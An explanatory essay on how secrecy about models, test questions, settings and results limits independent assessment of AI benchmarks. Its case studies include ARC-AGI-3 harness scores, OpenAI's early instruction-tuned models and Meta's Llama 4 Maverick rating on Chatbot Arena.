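# Scarce public benchmarks for deployed AI models and their effect on outside assessment

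## What can be public or private in testing a model

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through chatbots, coding assistants and agents. Developers and outside researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may include answering exam questions, repairing faulty programs or playing puzzle games. Buyers use the scores to compare products, forecasters use them to estimate the pace of progress, and safety researchers use them to judge when a model might be able to do harm.

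Benchmarks have influenced funding and attention in AI for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two turning points. In 1987, a US defence agency's speech-transcription benchmark showed that the most advanced AI systems of the time did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and funding returned.

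In 2026, developers publish tables of scores when they launch a model. But outsiders often lack a score that they can fairly compare with another, that comes from someone other than the developer, and that describes the model people actually use. Secrecy at several points in testing can cause this, and there are good reasons for some of that secrecy.

### From base model to product

The word "model" can mean several different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of making one. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text and other data. They then train the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This first training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not consistently helpful, and may well continue a question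 with more questions.

Developers tune a model in several ways. They can train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the kind they do not. For mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that they can check for correctness. They usually alternate between tuning and testing until the results satisfy them, so they have a series of private test results before anyone outside hears of the tuned model.

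The company then builds a product around the tuned model. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It adds filters that block harmful requests or answers, and tools such as web search. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. "Deployed model" here means the version customers use, with its system prompt, filters and tools. An internal model is one that a company's own staff use but that the company has not released. Developers keep adjusting the product after release, often with more tuning.

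These distinctions now matter more for testing because recent gains, according to the safety report, have come increasingly from tuning and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from making models larger. A base model's score is therefore a poor guide to the product. The research group Epoch AI runs many benchmarks itself and tests only tuned versions. It reports no results on those benchmarks for models that companies deploy only internally, because it cannot run them.

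### One model, two scores

A benchmark score applies to one version of a model in one harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and settings with which a tester runs the benchmark. The harness can make a large difference. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, published results for it on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

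The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The second harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record of long games. With that memory, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none", about 34 points above its score in the standard harness at the maximum setting.

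OpenAI had already described the mechanism in July, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support its explanation.

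Both harnesses are valid. The standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions. The other shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, so the second score is probably closer to what customers get. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the widely shared comparison misled readers by mixing the two, setting Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, had printed the comparison.

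### Five things that can be public or secret

A test of a model involves at least five separate things, and a developer or tester can publish or withhold each of them.

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Anyone can download it or pay to use it | Only the developer and chosen partners can use it |
| The test questions | Anyone can read the tasks and answers | Only the tester holds them |
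| The test's design | The tester explains what the test measures, how the tasks came about and why the score means anything | Readers get a name and a number |
| The results | All the scores appear, including the poor ones | The developer keeps some or all of the scores |
| The settings of the run | A reader knows the version, prompt, tools and number of attempts | The score appears without them |

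A benchmark's questions can be secret while its results are public, but people often miss this distinction when they call a benchmark "private". Suppose a university chemist writes 300 new questions and keeps them secret. She tests the current models of seven companies, then publishes every score along with the version names, the wording of her instructions and an account of how colleagues checked the questions. Readers cannot check an individual question, but they can see which model did better and under what conditions.

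Suppose a company runs a public coding benchmark on a model it has not released and puts the score in a memo to its directors. Outsiders can read the questions and still learn nothing about the model. They could run the test themselves if the model were on sale, but because it is internal, the memo is the only source for its score.

Providers can publish all of their test results, none of them, or a selection, such as only the favorable ones. *GardenBench* (2026) describes evaluation as largely a closed-door practice, in which providers can choose the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the others. Keeping test questions secret does not prevent selective reporting. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that a developer can try many private versions of a model on a secret test and announce only the best result.

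### Why developers and testers keep things private

The main argument for keeping test questions secret is contamination, which occurs when the questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers gather that data from across the internet, so it can easily include a benchmark posted on a public web page. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, for a time a standard test of programming ability. The model writes repairs for 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic checks test whether each repair works.

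*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had one model question three others, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns to find out what each remembered of the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem. OpenAI compared this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Deliberate cheating is easy too. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an experiment in which small, old models were trained directly on a public benchmark to game its leaderboard, and concludes that open tests should be used alongside private or changing ones.

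Many testers keep some or all of their test material private. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores only on question sets that it keeps wholly or partly private. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, marks five of the nine tests in its main index as private in its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and those five carry 60% of the weight. The US standards institute NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

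Secret questions can still leak, however, because a tester who reaches a model over the internet has to send them to the company hosting it, which could store them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses terms that forbid storing the questions or training on them, where the provider offers such terms. Its makers withhold only the live test items and publish the method, the results and some sample questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend secret questions and a public design in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

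Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models kept failing, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in the checks or the description. Many correct repairs had counted as failures. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. Anyone with the time could have done this work on the public questions, but readers have to trust the tester to do it on secret ones.

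Dangerous content is a second good reason to hide questions. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need questions and model answers that would themselves help. According to the safety report, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The same reasoning applies to test transcripts, since a model's successful answer may be more dangerous to publish than the question. It seldom applies to the overall score, which might help an attacker choose a model but does not reveal the method.

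Contamination and danger can justify keeping test questions secret, but neither does much to justify keeping results secret. A published percentage contains no questions for a later model to memorise. A company that withholds its results needs another justification, and there are three possible ones.

The most serious argument for keeping results private is commercial secrecy. The safety report accepts that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets, but it also notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and deploy most advanced models, especially internal ones. The argument is strong for training methods but weaker for scores, which do not show how a developer achieved them. A score for an unreleased model does show rivals how far ahead the company is and perhaps when to expect a launch. That seems to justify delaying publication,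 or sharing the score with an evaluator in confidence, more than withholding it permanently.

Cost is the second reason an independent result may not exist. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, which is more than many academic groups can afford. Cost doesn't explain why a developer withholds the score from a run it has already paid for, though it may explain why the developer never repeated the run on the final version.

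Models and their published scores also change quickly. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) counted major releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week of September 2026, and complained that the scores came with very little information about how the companies had obtained them. OpenAI revised five of its metrics for Astra after the launch. A developer might fairly object that a score for last month's version would mislead people about this month's, though a date and version name beside the score would solve most of that problem.

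### How settings change a score on GPQA Diamond

The settings are the easiest of the five things to overlook, because they look like technical detail. GPQA Diamond is a good example for seeing their effect, since it is about as simple as a benchmark gets. It has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so blind guessing scores 25%. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a ready-made version of the test, gives the human expert score as 69.7%. The best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Artificial Analysis lists the test among its legacy evaluations.

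The questions and answers are the same for everyone, but each tester chooses the prompt template, the wording that surrounds each question. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared the templates in four widely used testing programs and found that all four differed. One asks for the correct answer and adds "Let's think step by step". Two require the last line to be the word "Answer" and a letter. The fourth asks for the letter without mentioning steps. Only some add a system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

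The programs also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher values its choices vary more. The defaults in the four programs range from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference was not statistically significant, although it looks like a real effect and a company could put the 80% in an announcement. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.77 and *n* = 198, it is three percentage points, so two runs can easily differ by six points, or twelve questions, through luck alone. Epoch AI saw variation of that size even when it kept the settings the same.

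Repeating a test evens out the chance variation in a model's answers but does not add questions, so some uncertainty remains. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of three points either way. Its announced score was 65%. A ten-point gap is hard to explain by chance, and Epoch AI attributed it to differences in settings. It could not say which settings differed, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

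Strict marking can lower a weak model's score even more. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch AI's runs, well below random guessing. They had not formatted their answers as required, and the scoring program gave no credit for correct answers in the wrong format.

The number of attempts can change what a score means. A tester may average over attempts, count a question as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@*k*), or require all *k* to succeed (pass^*k*). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time and so completes all of three attempts only about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, at least one of the three succeeds more than 98% of the time, so all three percentages correctly describe the same system. Pass@*k* makes little sense on a four-option test, because independent blind guessing would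 score 25% with one attempt and 68% with the best of four.

A developer could also ask a model each question many times and submit its most common answer, which tends to raise the score if the model is right more often than not. Epoch AI found no sign of this in leading developers' GPQA Diamond scores, which agreed with the scores from its own reruns.

With current reasoning models, prompts and temperatures usually make little difference on a test this simple. The effects grow when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. According to Epoch AI, changing the software that runs the agent moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The set of problems used for the benchmark also varies. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 in one evaluation because of technical trouble, and Epoch AI uses 484, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench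 Verified*.

The company that hosts the model can also introduce errors. In Epoch AI's tests, some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and one never received the instruction on how hard the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. No common standard yet covers such choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that NIST released for comment in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

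### What an outsider needs

To judge progress from one model to the next, an outsider needs results for each model on the same test. The model versions and the harness must be known, and the developer must not have controlled the run. The questions can stay secret as long as every model gets the same ones.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, a gain of 55 points. A widely shared comparison implied a gain of 92 points. Readers could correct it because ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores and labelled the harness used for each. If a model were used only inside the company that built it, readers would not have those labels or be able to rerun the test.

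## OpenAI's first instruction-tuned models, 2022 to 2023

In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a group of language models tuned to follow instructions. Customers used them through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send text to a model and receive its answer. A stronger version, text-davinci-002, followed later that year. Anyone could pay to test it, but many who did were wrong about how OpenAI had trained it.

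### What outsiders believed about text-davinci-002

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT described tuning a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compared the model's answers, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

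OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a simpler method it called FeedME. It collected answers written by people and answers from earlier models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, then trained the new model to imitate this fixed set. The model got no reward or penalty for its own answers. OpenAI introduced RLHF with the next version, text-davinci-003, in late 2022. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained the difference at the time, citing OpenAI's published index of models for researchers.

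The mistake spread partly because OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" both for the RLHF models in its paper and for the models on sale. OpenAI mentioned in a sidenote to the announcement that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication, but few readers noticed.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, appeared in November 2022 with "due to RLHF" in its title. Its pseudonymous author, janus, had noticed that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time to odd questions such as "are bugs real?". Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the stock replies.

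Janus blamed RLHF, which was plausible because training for reward often makes a model concentrate on a few successful outputs. Later that month, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported learning from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The essay's acknowledgements thank people at OpenAI.

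The observations still held after the correction, but they were no longer evidence about RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Its first version made a second mistake about OpenAI's models by using davinci as the untuned comparison. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on a newer base model, code-davinci-002.

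One commenter still thought that RLHF had narrowed the model's range. Text-davinci-003 kept producing the same sort of cheerful verse, whereas text-davinci-002 could easily change form and subject. Measuring variety one word at a time might miss this, since a model's wording can vary even when all its stories end the same way. OpenAI's documentation could not settle the matter either. According to Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, the highly rated answers in FeedME came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up similar tendencies from their answers.

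Forum writers were still arguing about the episode in 2025. One accused OpenAI of lying, or at least of misleading people for ten months of 2022, and challenged others to name anyone who had understood the documentation correctly at the time. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but had done little to clear up the confusion. Janus took some of the blame and apologised for spreading the error. The sidenote makes it hard to call this a plain lie, but it did not work as disclosure because specialists missed it for most of a year.

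### HELM tests thirty models alike

In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), the first broad attempt to run open and closed models on the same tests. They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and measured up to seven qualities in each, including accuracy, bias and resistance to typing errors.

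Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios. The original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no evaluation datasets in common. HELM raised coverage to 96.0% and gave every model the same instructions and five worked examples.

Liang and colleagues could download ten of the models, and they reached another 17 through commercial APIs for $38,001. The remaining three were closed models, one from Anthropic and two from Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies gave the group access and covered the cost. The group had no access to Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, both of which it expected to do well. A company could still keep its models out of the comparison by refusing access.

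Text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy in HELM. Anthropic's tuned model was in the top three, although it was less than a tenth of the size of the second-place model. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning brought broad advantages. That conclusion depended on the comparison with untuned models, not on whether OpenAI had used RLHF. HELM treated code-davinci-002, the actual base model for text-davinci-002, as a programming model and sent it about 57,000 queries, compared with about 600,000 for text-davinci-002. On most tasks, the only OpenAI base models in the comparison were davinci and the smaller models in the same series.

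### Testing ChatGPT by hand

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At first it had no API, so researchers could not send it thousands of test questions automatically. Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) noted in *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets* that no systematic benchmark study of it existed as of 20 January 2023. By then millions of people were using the deployed model without independent results for it.

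Their own study covered 140 tasks and 255,000 responses. At first, a person typed each question into the ChatGPT website. At least two people then compared the response with the correct answer, and a third broke any tie. Once OpenAI opened an API, the team used the version available there, gpt-3.5-turbo, and marked many of the answers with a program.

ChatGPT scored 67.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, without worked examples. Google's PaLM had scored 69.3% with five examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ChatGPT averaged 69.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, above the average human rater's 67.7%. Smaller models trained specifically for a single task beat it on most of the language-understanding tests in SuperGLUE.

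The most useful finding for later testers was that scores could differ between versions of a model. Laskar and colleagues gave 11 tasks to the website's 15 December version and to gpt-3.5-turbo. Several tasks changed the meaning of a familiar symbol to see whether the model would follow the new definition. When the models had to answer directly, the December version averaged about 67% and the later one about 42%. When they wrote out their reasoning, the gap was about three points.

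### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) included a rare direct comparison of a base model with its tuned version. OpenAI tested both models on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

Some exam scores rose or fell substantially, which the averages do not show. The score in Advanced Placement chemistry, an American school exam, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while the score in microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. These exams are short, so some of the change is probably due to chance. OpenAI left out the written-answer sections because the tuned model's ability to follow instructions would have given it an advantage.

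Tuning also damaged the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time.

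To calculate calibration error, testers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On a subset of MMLU, the error rose from 0.007 for the GPT-4 base model to 0.074 after tuning, or from under one percentage point to more than seven. But the tuned model did much better than the base model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. The base model had barely improved over GPT-3.5 on that test.

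The base model's results thus predicted the tuned model's average exam score well and its scores in individual subjects less well, but were misleading about its calibration and truthfulness. An outsider with only these results would not have known which of them to trust as a guide to the tuned model.

OpenAI ran its standard academic benchmarks on the GPT-4 base model, which it did not offer to the public, and reported 86.4% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. Outside testers later measured 83.7% for the March version that OpenAI sold, also with five examples. Tuning or different prompts could explain the gap, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the base model to find out which.

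The exam results were also hard to check. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had not released its question sets, and instead used an exam from the researchers' own university. ChatGPT scored 24 points out of 40 with GPT-4 and 20.5 with GPT-3.5, which supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement but doesn't confirm its size.

### The whole series under matched settings

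The 83.7% comes from *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study by a team from ByteDance and the University of Illinois. The team tested more than ten leading models, along with OpenAI's older models from GPT-3 onwards, on more than 20 benchmarks. On each benchmark, every model got the same prompts and number of worked examples, and a program extracted the final answer from its response. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, with one attempt at each.

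| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model (GPT-3) | 34.3 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci with FeedME | 46.7 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | New base model, trained on text and code | 69.1 | 60.2 | 24.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 with FeedME | 62.1 | 47.3 | 29.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 with RLHF | 63.7 | 59.4 | 57.6 |

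text-davinci-002 scored seven points lower on MMLU and 13 points lower on GSM8K than its real base model. Its large gain over davinci seems to show a benefit from tuning but came from the new base model. This weakens HELM's inference about instruction tuning. The scoring method strengthens this conclusion because it penalises answers in the wrong format, which base models give more often.

In programming, by contrast, RLHF nearly doubled the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt. It did not increase the number the model could solve with repeated attempts. When Zheng and colleagues allowed 100 attempts at each problem, code-davinci-002 solved 91.5% and text-davinci-003 solved 89.6%.

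The team also found that newer versions sometimes scored worse. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's score on mathematics problems in ten languages fell from 82.2% to 68.7%, while its score on a word-prediction test rose by nine points. In September 2023, GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website scored 84.8% on HumanEval, a programming test, while the June version in the API scored 66.4%. Someone relying on the API score would have underestimated the programming help that ChatGPT subscribers were getting.

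### Why nobody can repeat the tests

Zheng and colleagues described their work as urgent because OpenAI had already scheduled the older models for removal. *PSA*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the company's notice that davinci and text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 would shut down on 4 January 2024. In *Old models are already gone*, a developer who still needed GPT-3 for tests complained of losing access before that date. Microsoft sold some of the same models through its Azure cloud service, and *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 as the last day for customers already using text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002.

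OpenAI had never released these models for download, so outsiders had no copy to test once the companies switched them off. Anyone who saved the files of an open model in HELM, such as Meta's OPT, can still run it. A company can also change a closed model without notice before shutting it down. *Clembench* (2023), which tested chat models by having them play word games, could report only the date of each test and whatever version information the companies provided.

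The recommended substitutes are different models from the ones they replace. *OpenAI Deprecation Summary* lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for text-davinci-003, but in GPT-Fathom it scored 75.8% on GSM8K, 16 points more than text-davinci-003. The model davinci-002 is easy to confuse with text-davinci-002, but OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes it as a base model without instruction tuning.

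Liang and colleagues published all of HELM's prompts and responses, and Laskar and colleagues did the same for ChatGPT, so readers can still regrade those answers. But nobody can ask a withdrawn model a new question or reword an old one. GPT-Fathom gives text-davinci-003 a score of 63.7% on MMLU in its main results and 65.4% in a later comparison, both with five examples, and nobody can now rerun the model to find out why the scores differ. Nor can anyone collect the longer samples of poetry and fiction needed to test whether RLHF made text-davinci-003's output less varied than text-davinci-002's.

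## Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and let anyone download it, so outsiders can still test it, unlike OpenAI's early tuned models, which became untestable once OpenAI switched them off. But the best-known score in Meta's announcement came from a different version of Maverick, which Meta did not release. That score was a rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers and vote on them. The voters were independent of Meta, and the site rated every model on the same scale, but for about a week it had no rating for the version that people could download.

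### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, a group of researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The organisers call each comparison a battle. Visitors keep bringing new requests, which reduces the risk of contamination. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) set out the method and came with a dataset of 100,000 votes. According to LMArena (2025), the site had collected more than three million votes and rated more than 400 models by May 2025. The organisers have renamed the site twice, first to LMArena and then to Arena.

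A plain win percentage would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of paired contests. Each model gets a rating, and its chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

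A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The 10 and the 400 follow the convention for chess ratings, as realcwl explains in *You don't know LMSYS*. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. With a 20-point lead, A's chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%, so the trailing model would win about 47 of every 100 battles that don't end in a tie. With a 100-point lead, A's chance is 64%.

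Presentation influences voters too, so the Arena also offers a ranking with "style control". It treats the length and formatting of answers as separate influences on the vote and estimates how the models would compare without them.

### Second place, then 32nd

Meta announced an Arena rating of 1417 for Maverick. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows Gemini at 1440 just before the launch. Maverick was in second place, and by the rating formula it would have won about 47% of its battles against Gemini.

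Meta disclosed that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it described as optimised for conversation, but did not explain how far this version differed from the one it had released. Users soon noticed a difference. The academic Ethan Mollick compared answers from the two and wrote "They aren't close", in a post that appears in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that were still setting the models up, and denied that Meta had trained them on test questions. Setup trouble may well explain some of the poor answers, but it can't explain the whole difference, since the version on the Arena was not the one Meta had released.

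On 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the requests, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of rival models, with frequent emoticons. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena then added the released version under its own name, and on 12 April that version ranked 32nd.

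Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* points out that 32nd place put Maverick behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Arena measures what its visitors prefer, and The Decoder noted that many of the models on the list were only marginally apart, so 32nd should not be treated as Maverick's true place among the world's models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time, on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

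The Arena bears some of the responsibility. Its March 2024 policy (LMSYS, 2024) limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use through an API or a public service. The experimental version seems to have been available in none of these ways, yet the Arena listed it. Meta's own account has also become less favourable. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

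### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Meta had also tried versions other than the experimental one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private Meta variants on the Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. They argued that such private testing and unequal access to data had distorted the rankings. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The authors disclosed this and explained that the study grew out of Cohere's experience in 2024, when one of its models seemed to be getting too few battles. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to look closely at their interpretations, though outsiders can check many of the underlying numbers.

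The study combined records of about two million battles with the history of the public leaderboard, which covered 243 models from 42 providers. Those records leave out private variants, so a program looked for them by visiting the Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models to identify themselves and their developers. It collected 5,864 battles and found 27 variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A smaller search, on the leaderboard for models that read images, found another 16 from Meta. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify their developers.

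Singh and colleagues called private testing of many variants an unstated policy. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers could test multiple variants. That suggests the existing policy did not, and a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity.

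Private variants also bring in data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request the model receives there. Based on each provider's share of battles, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to 41 models whose makers had released more than the weights. The Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the sides differ mainly in what they call open. The Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable for visitors.

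Training on Arena data can raise a model's score on Arena-style requests. Visitors sometimes repeat requests, and 7.3% of the ones Cohere's models received in December 2024 came back word for word in January. Singh and colleagues tuned three copies of a small Cohere base model in the same way, except that Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of an older Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 42.7% with the 30% share and 49.9% with the 70% share. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

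The Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a machine judge, and that the result therefore shows nothing about votes on the live site. That goes too far, because ArenaHard scores have had a 98.6% correlation with Arena ratings. But that correlation comes from models trained in the ordinary way, and a model tuned on Arena requests might do better with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like requests, but weak evidence of how much it would raise a model's Arena rating.

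Singh and colleagues' last complaint was that models disappear from battles. The Arena's code listed 47 as retired, but they counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. Old votes still count towards the ratings, even though users' requests change over time. The share of requests in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, one model usually lost to another on the first task and beat it on the second. Retiring it before the second task became common changed the order of all four. A second simulation showed that ratings also become unreliable when groups of models rarely meet. Both examples are artificial, so they show that retirement can distort the ranking, but not how much it distorted the Arena's.

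### The best of 27 equal models

Every Arena rating has some error because it is based on a limited number of votes. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of a rating more than two standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one of the 27 gets such a rating is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. If the company keeps the variant with the highest rating, that rating will on average be two standard errors above the truth, although that variant is no better than the other 26.

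The standard error of an Arena rating depends on the number of votes. Before the Llama launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating had a 95% margin of error of plus or minus eight points after 5,121 votes, or a standard error of about four points. After 1,000 votes, the minimum under the Arena's current rules, the standard error would be about nine points.

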